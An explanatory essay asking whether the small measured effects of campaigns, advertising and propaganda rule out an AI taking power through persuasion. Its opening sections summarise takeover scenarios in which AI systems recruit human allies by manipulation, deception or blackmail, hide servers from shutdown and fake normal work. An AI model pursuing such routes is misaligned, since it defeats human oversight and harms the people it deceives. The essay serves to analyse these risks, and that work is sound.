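# Mass persuasion and AI takeover: what small measured effects do and do not rule out

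## What does weak mass persuasion have to do with AI takeover?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future without humans granting it or being able to take it back. Writers who think this is possible have described several routes, including hacking, developing new weapons and accumulating money. Most of these routes depend on people at some point, since someone has to rent the servers, overlook the warning signs or hand over authority. The question of how well an AI could influence humans therefore comes up in most takeover arguments.

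For about a century, researchers in economics and political science have tried to measure how advertising, election campaigns and propaganda affect people, and they have usually found that such efforts change few minds. Some people conclude from this that a human-level AI could not gain power by persuading people. "Human-level" here means that the AI does intellectual and social work about as well as the most able humans, though it may run faster and in many copies.

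### Social skill in takeover arguments

The best-known account is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which lists six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. By social manipulation, Bostrom means modelling people's psychology and persuading them. An AI could use it to recruit human supporters, to talk the people guarding an isolated computer into connecting it to the internet, or to persuade a government to adopt some policy.

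Bostrom counts an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, according to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading-group guide to the relevant chapter. An AI with that much social skill would by definition out-persuade every human, so the poor results of human campaigners are a weak argument against it. But greater intelligence might not bring such power, an objection the guide quotes from the computer scientist Ernest Davis's review of Bostrom's book. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might stand to humans as a human stands to a mouse. Davis asks what follows if the better comparison is an elephant and a mouse, where the larger brain brings no comparable mastery.

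In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. On the estimates he uses, which assume that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, its makers could use the computers that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more efficiently, and their number might reach billions.

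Karnofsky argues that AIs would try to keep humans from switching off their servers by looking for property safe from shutdown, which human allies could help them get. The AIs might recruit these allies through manipulation, deception, blackmail or honest promises of better treatment later. The allies would then rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the arrangement hard for the authorities to detect. He also describes means other than recruiting allies, such as AIs faking the outward signs of normal work on a company's own machines or already operating military equipment. He concedes that these details are speculative, and his case rests mainly on the AIs' numbers and resources. He also sets aside the question of why AIs would want any of this.

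### The objection in four steps

The objection from weak mass persuasion applies to takeover by social skill at the human level. Set out as an argument, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Skilled, well-funded humans move few people by mass persuasion.
2. A human-level AI would do no better.
3. Taking power by social skill requires moving many people.
4. So a human-level AI could not take power that way.

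The argument looks valid, but only if "few" and "many" are measured on the same scale. In an electorate of 100 million, a campaign that moves one voter in a hundred has moved a million people, which is a small share but may be enough to decide a close election. Someone could also accept the conclusion in full and still worry about hacking or weapons research.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a forum post whose author rejects the conclusion, reports a more general version of the thought behind it. The post describes a friend's view that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market nobody finds easy profits lying about, because other traders have already taken them. Likewise, on this view, easy tricks for gaining power do not stay easy for long: humans notice a new method of manipulation, adapt to it and push back, as computer software does not. A commenter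 on the same post adds an argument from evolution. Persuading other people has affected human reproductive success for a very long time, whereas proving theorems has not, so human brains may already be close to well tuned for persuasion, and machines should overtake humans in mathematics long before they do so in talk. (The commenter half withdraws the point, since language models already seem fairly persuasive.)

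Some critics dispute the premise that skilled humans move few people. They argue that even if the average campaign has little effect, a handful of individuals, such as Adolf Hitler or L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, won enormous or fanatical followings. A defender can answer that this is selection on success, because it judges a method only by those who succeeded with it. Another objection to the premise is statistical. A campaign may have had a small total effect because few people saw it, and in that case the total is a poor guide to how the message affected those who did.

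Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans in text conversations. These results directly challenge the premise that a human-level AI would do no better. The premise is also ambiguous, because an AI might do no better than a good canvasser in any one conversation and still achieve far more in total. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, describes how. A political campaign needs money and volunteers to knock on doors, and a film star cannot record a separate advertisement for each customer, but a chatbot can talk to millions of people at once and fit its message to what it knows about each of them (personalisation). Throughput, the amount of text and so the number of claims that a persuader can deliver in a given time, is a further advantage that does not depend on eloquence.

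Other critics do not dispute either premise but deny that taking power requires persuading many people. Bostrom's book suggests that a single pliable accomplice would probably be enough for the secret stage of a takeover. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* proposes that an AI could back several ambitious people, drop those who fail and put more effort into those who make progress. Or it could win over the head of an AI company, whose models write code for much of the world and talk to hundreds of millions of users. The post is about superintelligence, so its examples do not automatically apply to an AI with only human skill. But for either kind of AI, if a few well-placed people are enough, the relevant question is how hard they are to win over, not whether mass campaigns work.

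### Persuasion, mobilisation, trade and threats

"Social skill" covers more than persuasion experiments measure. Persuasion here means changing what someone believes, prefers or intends through communication, without payment or threats. It includes lies that work through the victim's beliefs. Mobilisation means getting people who already support a cause to act on it, for instance by voting, donating or marching. A party that drives its supporters to the polls mobilises them without changing anyone's mind. Social skill also includes trade, which means giving the other side something it wants in return for help, and threats, which penalise refusal.

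Karnofsky's list of ways to recruit allies includes persuasion (manipulation and deception), threats (blackmail) and offers of trade (a promise of good treatment after the takeover). *Persuasion* (2009), the standard survey of the field by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, separates persuasion from the other two in almost the same way. It counts only messages and excludes monetary incentives and outright coercion. Studies of the kind it reviews can therefore support the claim that messages persuade few people, but they don't measure how many people an AI could hire or frighten.

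Their survey does include mobilisation. In one early study, the political scientist Harold Gosnell gave 3,000 Chicago voters a card reminding them to register for the 1924 election, and gave no card to another 2,700. Registration was 42% among those who got the card and 33% among the rest. That difference is large for a single reminder, but it is a difference in whether people acted, and is no evidence that the card changed anyone's politics.

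### How researchers measure persuasion

Gosnell's 2,700 voters without a card were a control group, which does not get the message and is used to estimate what would have happened without it. A campaign with no control group cannot tell how much of a rise in support came from its message and how much from the news. The best studies assign people to the two groups at random so that, on average, the groups differ only in whether they got the message.

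The gap between Gosnell's groups was 9 percentage points. A percentage point measures the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 50% to 51% is one percentage point, even though it is a 2% increase on the starting figure. In many other experiments, people rate how strongly they agree with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and the result is the average shift in their ratings, also given in points. An average shift of 5 points on such a scale could mean that everyone moved by 5 points or that one person in ten moved by 50, so it does not mean that 5% of people changed sides.

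The setting of an experiment also matters. A field experiment is a randomised trial in a real setting, such as a live election campaign, where people can throw a leaflet away or never open the door. In a survey experiment, recruited participants see a message or hold a conversation and then answer questions. They have agreed to pay attention, they answer within minutes, and they usually report an opinion, whereas a field experiment can often record an action. For these reasons alone, we should expect larger effects from survey experiments. DellaVigna and Gentzkow exclude laboratory studies and work that relies mainly on self-reported attitudes from their review.

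Some effects also fade. Persistence is the share of an immediate effect that remains at a later measurement. If a conversation raises support for a policy by 10 points and 4 of those points remain a month later, persistence is 40%. *Artificial Influence* discusses an old warning by the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues that people may appear persuaded without any lasting change in behaviour. The persistence a persuader needs depends on the plan. Ten minutes of belief in a false story may be enough to get a guard to open a door, but a mass movement needs followers who still believe the next year.

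### The persuasion rate

A message's total effect depends on how many people it reaches and how many of them already agreed with it. To compare studies that differ in these ways, DellaVigna and Gentzkow use the persuasion rate, f. It is the share of people whose choice a message changes, out of those it reaches who were not already convinced.

The formula follows from a simple model. Let y0 be the share of people who would choose the promoted option without any message. Let e be the share of a group that receives the message. Those who can still change are the remaining 1 − y0, and of these a share e hears the message and a share f of the hearers changes its choice. The share of the group that ends up choosing the option is then y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0). Write this once for the treatment group (T) and once for the control group (C), subtract, and solve for f:

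f = (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Suppose a new television channel supports a Yes vote in a referendum. It reaches an extra 20% of households in the towns that can receive it, everybody votes, and Yes gets 51% there against 50% in similar towns without the channel. The persuasion rate is 0.01/0.20 × 1/0.50 = 0.10, or 10%. Of every 1,000 voters in the towns with the channel, 200 watch it. About 100 of those would have voted Yes anyway, and 10 of the other 100 change their vote. Those 10 voters raise the Yes share by only one percentage point, but they are one in ten of the viewers the channel could have won over.

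The gap can be even wider. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one point, but only 10% of the voters receive it and 80% would have voted anyway, so the persuasion rate is 50%.

Researchers seldom observe y0, so they usually substitute the control group's figure, which is safe if few people in that group got the message or if the effect is small. In elections, a message can bring out non-voters as well as switch voters from one side to the other, so DellaVigna and Gentzkow multiply the change in vote share per person reached by turnout/(1 − vC), where vC is the party's vote share in the control group. If only 60% of people in the referendum had voted, the rate would fall from 10% to about 6%.

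A more serious problem is that the simple model assumes exposure is random, when people choose what they watch. If the channel had attracted mostly opponents, so that only 60 of its 200 viewers would have voted Yes anyway, then 140 were open to change and the 10 converts are about 7% of them. With a friendly audience, the true rate would be above 10%. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2023), a paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, examines the measure formally and concludes that it generally does not estimate the causal rate of persuasion and often overstates it. Self-selection also limits what one can infer about a larger campaign. The calculation does not show that one in ten of the unconvinced among the other 800 voters, who did not watch the channel, would change their vote if someone showed them its message.

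## How many minds do campaigns and advertising change?

Election campaigns are the best test of the premise that skilled, well-funded humans change few people's minds. They spend heavily on persuasion, and some have let researchers randomly choose which voters to contact. Most of this research comes from the United States. Close to a general election, researchers there usually find that a message wins over at most one or two of every hundred voters it reaches, and they often cannot distinguish the effect from zero. In other settings, they find effects several times larger.

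### Mail, phone calls and doorstep visits

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 existing experiments on campaign contact and advertising with nine new studies of their own in a meta-analysis, which averages studies and gives the more precise ones more weight. Their best estimate is that contact and advertising have no effect on which candidate people choose in general elections, where candidates of rival parties compete for an office. On the older studies alone, their best guess was that contact in the last two months before an election persuades about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175.

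The older evidence on personal contact was thin. Eight studies close to an election gave an average effect of −2 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 1.7. Kalla and Broockman therefore worked with Working America, an organisation that canvasses door to door across the country, during the 2015 and 2016 elections. The organisation first recruited voters by mail for an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect the survey with the later visit. Canvassers then asked voters in the treatment group which issue mattered most to them and explained the candidates' records on it, while voters in the control group heard a placebo message. Both scripts opened the same way, so the researchers could compare only people who had come to the door. A second online survey then measured support for the candidates.

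The experiments that measured support within two months of the 2016 election had a pooled effect of about a quarter of a point in the wrong direction, with a standard error of one point. Kalla and Broockman then combined these and their other late studies with the older ones. They estimate that personal contact near an election has an effect of 0.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.50 to 1.66. Their estimate for mail, leaflets and advertisements is 0.28 points, with an interval from −0.27 to 0.83.

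"Zero" is therefore a rounded figure. The data are compatible with three extra votes from every two hundred conversations, and Kalla and Broockman accept that many effects too small to detect could add up over a whole campaign. Even at the top of the interval, though, the persuasion rate in an evenly divided race would be only about 3%. Low reach cannot explain the result for doorstep visits, because the estimates cover only people who spoke to a canvasser. Incompetent canvassing cannot explain it either, because in North Carolina the same organisation raised turnout by nearly 2 points, 43% more than one would expect from earlier research on doorstep visits.

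### Political advertisements

A small average effect could hide a few very persuasive advertisements among many ineffective ones, or large effects on particular kinds of people. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck looked for such differences during the 2016 presidential campaign in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Over 29 weeks, they ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people, using 49 real advertisements. Each participant watched one or two campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, and then answered a short survey.

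The average advertisement moved ratings of the candidate it was about by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, in the intended direction. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.7, so the true effect could be zero or about two points. Attacks worked about as well as praise. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, and whether a candidate or an outside group had paid made little difference.

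How much better were the best advertisements? Coppock and colleagues estimate that the true effects on vote intention have a standard deviation of 2 points across experiments. On that figure, an advertisement two standard deviations above the average would move nearly five people in a hundred. They regard this as small, and it is nothing like mass conversion, though a campaign manager would be delighted with it. The estimate is itself uncertain, since the tests did not clearly establish that effects on voting differed at all. The evidence that they were uniform is also weaker than it first looked. *Errata*, a later list of corrections to the paper, changes the result of one test for such differences from a p-value of 0.96 to one of 0.0961. (A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large by chance if there were really none.)

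These were survey experiments, so the participants paid more attention than most people do at home. But they saw one or two extra advertisements in a campaign that had aired hundreds of thousands, and the effect of one more advertisement is a poor guide to the effect of them all.

*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring the effect of a whole campaign by taking advertisements away. For the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election, Meta, which owns both platforms, replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen participants with other advertisements. The study covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, including the control groups. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week.

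Allcott and colleagues detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, trust in the election, feelings about the candidates or turnout. They can rule out effects larger than about 0.7 percentage points on turnout and 2.7 points on the vote gap between Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Another group of Facebook users lost only the advertisements that campaigns had targeted using their own voter data, and the researchers found no reliable effect in that group either.

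This is the largest recent addition to the evidence, and it gives no reason to raise the older estimates. But it is a weaker test of persuasion than its size suggests. Only 26% of the presidential advertisements Facebook users saw aimed to persuade, while 46% asked for donations, and the parties mostly showed their advertisements to their own supporters. Only about one in 200 of the Facebook users Meta invited completed the first survey. Advertising with small effects can also still be worth the money. The results are compatible with up to 30 net votes for every $1,000 spent, whereas an earlier study of television estimated about 6.

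Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured the effect of online advertisements using actual votes instead of surveys. They randomly assigned the advertisements to voting precincts, recorded more than 1.1 million showings and compared the precincts' results. The effect on the Democratic vote share was again small.

### Commercial advertising

Television advertising for consumer goods such as shampoo and soup also tends to have small effects, even though it does not have to overcome lifelong party loyalties. In a 2021 study of 288 brands, the economists Bradley Shapiro, Günter Hitsch and Anna Tuchman found much smaller effects on sales than earlier research had, and many that they could not distinguish from zero. For the median brand, doubling the advertising would have raised sales by about 1%. More than 80% of brands were losing money on the last dollar they spent on advertising.

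Their study used sales records and was not a randomised trial. Most of the brands were already familiar, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when people first hear of a product. But the results count against the idea that campaigns struggle only because politics is unusually polarised.

### Where persuasion works better

Kalla and Broockman found clear average effects in primaries and ballot measures. Voters in a primary cannot choose by party because the candidates are all competing for the same party's nomination. In a ballot measure, people vote directly on a proposal, and no party's name appears beside the options. Their own canvassers had one of their greatest successes in the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, where visits six weeks before the vote raised support for their candidate by about 11 points a week later. The estimate was still 9 points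 in the last week of the campaign, but by then it was too imprecise to exclude zero.

An experiment in North Carolina allows an even closer comparison. Canvassers argued for candidates for president and the Senate, with no detectable effect. They also left leaflets about the race for governor and a state Supreme Court race in which the ballot listed no parties. The leaflets raised support for the court candidate they promoted by about 9 points (standard error 4). The gain for the candidate for governor was under 4 points and could easily be chance. This is only one experiment, and some people may still have had the leaflet in front of them when they answered the survey.

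Campaigns have occasionally persuaded voters in general elections too. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group wrote to voters who had said in a survey that they shared its views. Many had not realised that their Republican senator did not consistently agree with them, and the letter reduced his support among them by about 4 points. In another campaign, the candidate met voters in person, with an estimated effect of 21 points, but the interval ran from almost zero to 41. Later studies in Britain and Italy found smaller effects.

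Early experiments can also help a campaign find the voters it might win over. In a short brief on their results, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that targeting this way in one state produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition. That gain is large compared with the average effect of zero, but the estimate comes from comparing voters over time rather than from random assignment, so it rests on stronger assumptions.

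Opinions on policy seem easier to change than votes. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) asked people to read newspaper opinion articles. Readers' views on the subject moved by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and the change lasted at least a month. The shift was about 8% of the scale's length, compared with about 1% for the presidential advertisements. The participants were not a representative sample and were reading for a study. They also had not been through months of campaigning on the topic.

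Deep canvassing is the best-known exception. The canvasser asks about the voter's own experiences, listens without judging and exchanges personal stories. In 2016, Broockman and Kalla published an experiment in which canvassers talked with voters in South Florida about transgender people for about ten minutes. The conversations reduced prejudice for at least three months. Broockman and Kalla later ran three more experiments with almost 7,000 voters. In one of these, on immigration, arguments alone had no effect, but the same conversations with an exchange of stories changed attitudes for at least four months. That change was small, about 0.08 standard deviations. The method seems to work, but the evidence is about attitudes towards a group of people, not the choice of a president, and each conversation takes a trained canvasser's time.

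### Effects that fade

Several campaigns have won support months before an election and then lost it again. In January 2006 Governor Rick Perry of Texas let four political scientists randomise part of his re-election advertising. Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011), in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, describe it as the first large experiment with paid political advertising, at a cost of about $2 million. They randomised when the television advertisements began in 18 media markets and how many ran each week, while interviewers polled voters every day.

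Perry's standing rose by an average of 4.73 percentage points in the weeks when the television advertisements ran, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. A week later the effect was −0.17 points. Radio advertisements had no significant effect even at the time. J-PAL calculates that a 5-point shift among 14 million Texans means 700,000 people, at a cost of less than $5 each, but the election was not held in the week of that shift.

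Kalla and Broockman compared this case with three others. The table below gives the effects in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Kalla and Broockman's figure for the immediate effect in Texas differs slightly from J-PAL's.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 (1.0) | −0.7 (2.1) | 1.6 (2.2) |
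| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 (1.7) | −0.2 (1.4) | 1.2 (1.8) |
| Canvassing, Ohio senator | 5.9 (2.4) | −0.2 (3.0) | −0.8 (2.1) |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 (2.4) | 1.9 (3.4) | not tested |

In all four campaigns, the early effect had mostly or entirely disappeared by the later survey. In the three that repeated the contact near the election, it no longer had a clear effect. Four campaigns are not many, the standard errors are large, and only in Ohio is the difference between early and late contact clearly more than chance would produce. Still, the pattern is a reason to distrust any experiment that measures persuasion immediately, long before people have to act on it.

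### Why are the effects so small?

Kalla and Broockman's main explanation is party loyalty. American voters increasingly agree with their own party, so few support one party but side with the other on an important issue. Telling a loyal Republican what the Democratic candidate believes will usually give him another reason to vote Republican. Even if he learns something he likes, the party's name on the ballot reminds him of everything else he associates with it. This explanation fits the larger effects in primaries, ballot measures and the North Carolina court race.

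A second cause is that by election day, people have already heard most of what a campaign could tell them from the news, and they remember what they care about. A leaflet that repeats it adds little. Months earlier, the same leaflet may tell people something new, or at least get them thinking about an issue, but that advantage disappears as they hear other arguments. The Oregon letter worked close to the election, perhaps because it told people something important that they had missed.

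Inattention must explain some failures, since people throw away leaflets and scroll past advertisements. But it cannot explain the doorstep results, because canvassers had the voter's attention for at least part of a conversation. It also does not explain the small effects in Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's experiments, where over 90% of those who watched a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one.

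People also often say that rival campaigns cancel each other out. Suppose each of two campaigns takes 5% of voters from the other. The totals are the same as if neither had campaigned, so anyone who looks only at them will conclude that campaigning does nothing. Huber and Arceneaux (2007) say that studies carried out after an election reveal so little about the effects of advertising partly because the two sides advertise almost equally in competitive presidential races.

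The argument that rival campaigns cancel each other out is right about totals, but it does not explain the results of randomised trials. If a campaign visits some voters and not others, its rival does not know who was visited, so its replies reach both groups. The difference between the groups therefore still measures the effect of the visit. Kalla and Broockman conclude that late campaign contact has no average effect, rather than an effect that the other side cancels.

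Rivals could still make each message less effective by leaving fewer people open to persuasion. Suppose a campaign's first message wins 3 points and each later message wins half as much as the one before. The total approaches 6 points, but the seventh message adds less than 0.05. An experiment that randomised the seventh message would find no effect, yet the campaign would lose nearly 6 points if it sent no messages.

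There is some evidence against this explanation too. Most voters in Kalla and Broockman's studies had received no other persuasive visit. Contact also worked in fiercely contested primaries. Coppock and colleagues found no clear difference in effect between advertisements shown in the most contested states, where people see far more of them, and those shown elsewhere. These checks cover campaign messages but cannot cover the news, conversations with friends and years of party politics, which reach everyone in an experiment whether or not a canvasser visits them.

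### Unopposed persuaders and better ones

An experiment in a contested election measures the effect of one more message on voters who have already heard from both sides. It cannot measure what would happen if only one side campaigned, or if one side also controlled the news. Texas in 2006 comes closer to that case because Perry's opponents ran no competing advertisements, according to a commentary on the blog Artepolitica. Perry gained about 5 points, far more than campaigns gain near a general election. But the gain disappeared within a week even though nobody was advertising against him, so opinions must sometimes drift back without a rival's help. To keep the gain, Perry would probably have had to keep advertising, which J-PAL says cost about $3 million a week at the largest volume. A persuader with no opponent and unlimited messages might be able to do this, but the experiment did not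 test it.

The trials are also weak evidence about a persuader far better than any campaign professional, because they compare messages written by professionals, who already work to find good ones. Hewitt et al. (2024), for example, analysed a large archive of randomised tests that the company Swayable had run on campaigns' own advertisements. If the best human advertisements differ little from the average ones, that suggests but does not prove a low ceiling for this kind of message in this kind of election. Kalla and Broockman themselves think better methods remain possible. They point to research on turnout, where psychologists' ideas produced sizable effects from kinds of contact that had once seemed weak.

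A defender of the objection can reply that more eloquence would not help campaigns. If a voter already knows the candidates and prefers one party on nearly everything, there may be no honest message that would change her vote, however clever its author. This seems right for presidential elections but less convincing for many of the things an AI might ask of people, such as renting it a server or following its advice at work. No party has told people what to think about these requests, and they may know very little about them, which makes the situation more like the court race in North Carolina. But shoppers have no party telling them what to buy either, and advertising still changes few of their purchases.

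## Does propaganda work better when one side controls the media?

Researchers can't randomly assign countries to a state monopoly on news, so they study persuasion that meets little opposition by finding accidents that exposed some people to more of it than others. For example, hills may block a radio signal in one village but not the next, or a cable company may add a channel in one town but not another. If the accident was unrelated to what people already believed, the broadcasts probably caused any later difference in votes or attitudes. These natural experiments are less reliable than randomised trials, because a village behind a hill may also be poorer or more remote, and researchers can only adjust for differences they can measure. But they cover years of exposure, whereas most election trials measured the effect of one more visit or leaflet.

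### Partisan broadcasters with rivals

Between 1996 and 2000, cable companies added the conservative channel Fox News in about a fifth of American towns. *The Fox News Effect* (2007), by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan, compared these towns with similar ones that did not get it. The Republican vote share rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with the channel. The paper estimates that Fox News persuaded 3 to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how the audience is counted. The low end, 3%, is about the highest rate consistent with the evidence on doorstep visits late in a general election.

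*Bias in Cable News* (2017), by Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu, uses a different accident: where each channel falls in the local line-up. People flicking through channels are more likely to stop at low numbers, so a channel's number affects how much they watch it. Where a lower number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points. Martin and Yurukoglu also modelled how viewers choose channels and how their politics change as a result. In the model, removing Fox News would have reduced the Republican presidential candidate's vote share by about half a point in 2000 and more than six points in 2008. The 2008 figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions, but it is reasonable to expect a larger effect from a channel with a larger audience that has been watching for years.

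Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had tens of millions of radio listeners in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 and attacked him in 1936. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Tianyi Wang, 2021) compares counties that received Coughlin's broadcasts well with counties where terrain weakened the signal. Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about 2.4 percentage points lower where exposure was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between counties). The effect was larger where more Catholics lived. Roosevelt still carried 46 of the 48 states, and the candidate Coughlin backed won about 2% of the vote.

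Coughlin and Fox News both had plenty of competitors. Russia in 1999 was closer to a monopoly, because NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About a quarter of the population could not receive it, largely because of where the transmitters stood. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya found in *Media and Political Persuasion* (2011) that access to NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3. These effects are very large by American standards, and they suggest that a government gains a lot when nobody contradicts it on television. But part of the difference may be due to the government's party being only about three months old, so that hardly anyone was loyal to it yet.

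### German radio before and after January 1933

In Germany, control of the radio changed while the transmitters and listeners stayed the same. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared districts with stronger and weaker radio signals. From 1929, the Weimar governments broadcast political news favourable to themselves, and the Nazi vote then grew more slowly in areas with radio access. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, his party controlled the radio for the last few weeks before the March election, and the Nazi vote grew faster in areas with access.

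The Nazis also used violence and arrested opponents in that campaign, so the national result is a poor measure of persuasion. But there is no obvious reason why stormtroopers would have been more active where radio reception was good, so comparing districts still gives some evidence of the broadcasts' effect. In the following months, radio helped the party recruit members. Later it led more people to attack Jews or denounce them to the authorities.

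Even when the Nazis had a monopoly on broadcasting, their broadcasts were most effective in places with a history of anti-Semitism. Where anti-Semitism had historically been low, Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts reduced support for the Nazis' message. The amount of exposure alone therefore cannot explain the broadcasts' effects.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. RTLM, the country's most popular radio station, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. Radio was the only source of news for most Rwandans.

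Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, worked out which Rwandan villages could receive RTLM, a radio station that incited people to genocide. Rwanda is so hilly that reception varied almost at random. He measured participation by how many people in each village were later prosecuted for violence. In total, 77,000 were prosecuted for taking part with militias and other organised groups, and 432,000 for less organised attacks. Villages with one standard deviation more coverage had 12 to 13% more participants. A second station, which did not incite genocide, had no such effect, so radio reception alone does not explain the result.

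Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. They include some 6,000 people in the militias from villages that could hear the station, and another 16,000 attributed to its influence on neighbouring villages. Those 22,000 are more than a quarter of everyone prosecuted for militia violence, whereas RTLM accounts for about 7% of the other participants. He thinks this fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the broadcasts won over a few influential villagers, who then recruited others face to face.

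The political scientist Scott Straus gives radio a smaller role. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), he studied the broadcasts' timing and content and who could hear them, and interviewed perpetrators. He rejects the common view that RTLM was a main cause of the genocide and doubts that it brought about most of the mobilisation. According to The Atlantic's *Kenyan Trial Asks, Can Journalism Be a War Crime?*, he concluded that the station had at worst a "second-order impact", and that in-person recruitment by local leaders was among the factors that mattered more. In a 2019 book chapter with the same title as the 2007 study, he accepts that broadcasts set off certain attacks, particularly in and around the capital.

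The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. If the station caused 10% of the participation, other things caused 90%, and both men think local organisers did much of the recruiting. But 51,000 people is a horrifying number, and "second-order" understates it.

It is also unclear how much of the effect was persuasion. RTLM told listeners that the government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsi or taking their property. A man might have joined in because he learned that he could loot his neighbour's house without going to prison. He would have been responding to an incentive, and his opinion of the Tutsi may not have changed. Prosecution records do not show which participants acted for this reason and which had come to believe that the Tutsi were about to attack.

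### Growing up under the Nazis

The longest exposure to propaganda that researchers have studied is growing up in Nazi Germany. Schools taught racial ideology throughout the curriculum, and children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to the subject. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects by comparing people born in different years, using national surveys from 1996 and 2006. They classed people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers on a seven-point scale to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

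Among people born before or after the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after adjusting for education and other characteristics. The gap was 3.9 points when Voigtländer and Voth left out everyone born from 1950 onwards. Across all seven survey questions about Jews, the 1930s group was also more hostile on average, by 0.35 points on the seven-point scale.

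An extra 5.8 points means that Nazi rule, which included control of the schools, turned roughly 6 in every 100 of those open to it into committed anti-Semites. The effect was probably larger in 1945, since the surveys took place more than fifty years after the regime fell, in a country whose official values had long been the opposite. Some respondents in 1996 would also have hidden their views from an interviewer. Even the measured effect lasted far longer than Rick Perry's gains from television advertising in Texas, which disappeared within a week.

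Birth year is a weaker natural experiment than a hill that blocks broadcasts, because people born in the 1930s also shared wartime bombing, hunger and defeat, any of which could have made them more hostile to outsiders. Men born in the 1920s also grew up partly under the Nazis, yet they were no more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that the most fanatical of these men volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had very high casualties, and show that fewer men of that age survived from places with more anti-Semitic activity. Their explanation is plausible, and women born in the 1920s do show the expected effect.

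The pattern across towns makes indoctrination a more likely cause than wartime hardship. The 1930s group was especially hostile in towns where anti-Semitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912. The local numbers of radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi party members did not predict how much more hostile that group was. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organisations caused most of the extra hostility. They had to infer this by elimination because Nazi schooling was much the same everywhere, leaving no town without it for comparison.

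### Do people check what they hear?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that humans are much harder to fool than most people think. If listeners had regularly lost out by believing what others told them, he reasons, they would have evolved to stop listening, and communication would have collapsed. So people must have ways of checking messages, which he calls "open vigilance". They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons offered for it, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has their interests at heart.

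Mass persuasion does badly on all these checks. The audience usually doesn't know the speaker and has no chance to raise objections and hear them answered, and the message often conflicts with what people think they know. Mercier concludes that propaganda succeeds mostly with people who were already inclined to agree, and often gives them a justification for something they wanted to do anyway. He draws on the historian Ian Kershaw, who found that Nazi propaganda worked best when it built on existing opinions. For instance, it failed to win general acceptance for the killing of disabled people.

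Much of the evidence fits Joseph Goebbels's view that propaganda has to be broadly in line with what people already believe. Nazi radio worked in anti-Semitic districts and backfired elsewhere, and Coughlin did best among his fellow Catholics. Voigtländer and Voth think their own results also support Goebbels's view.

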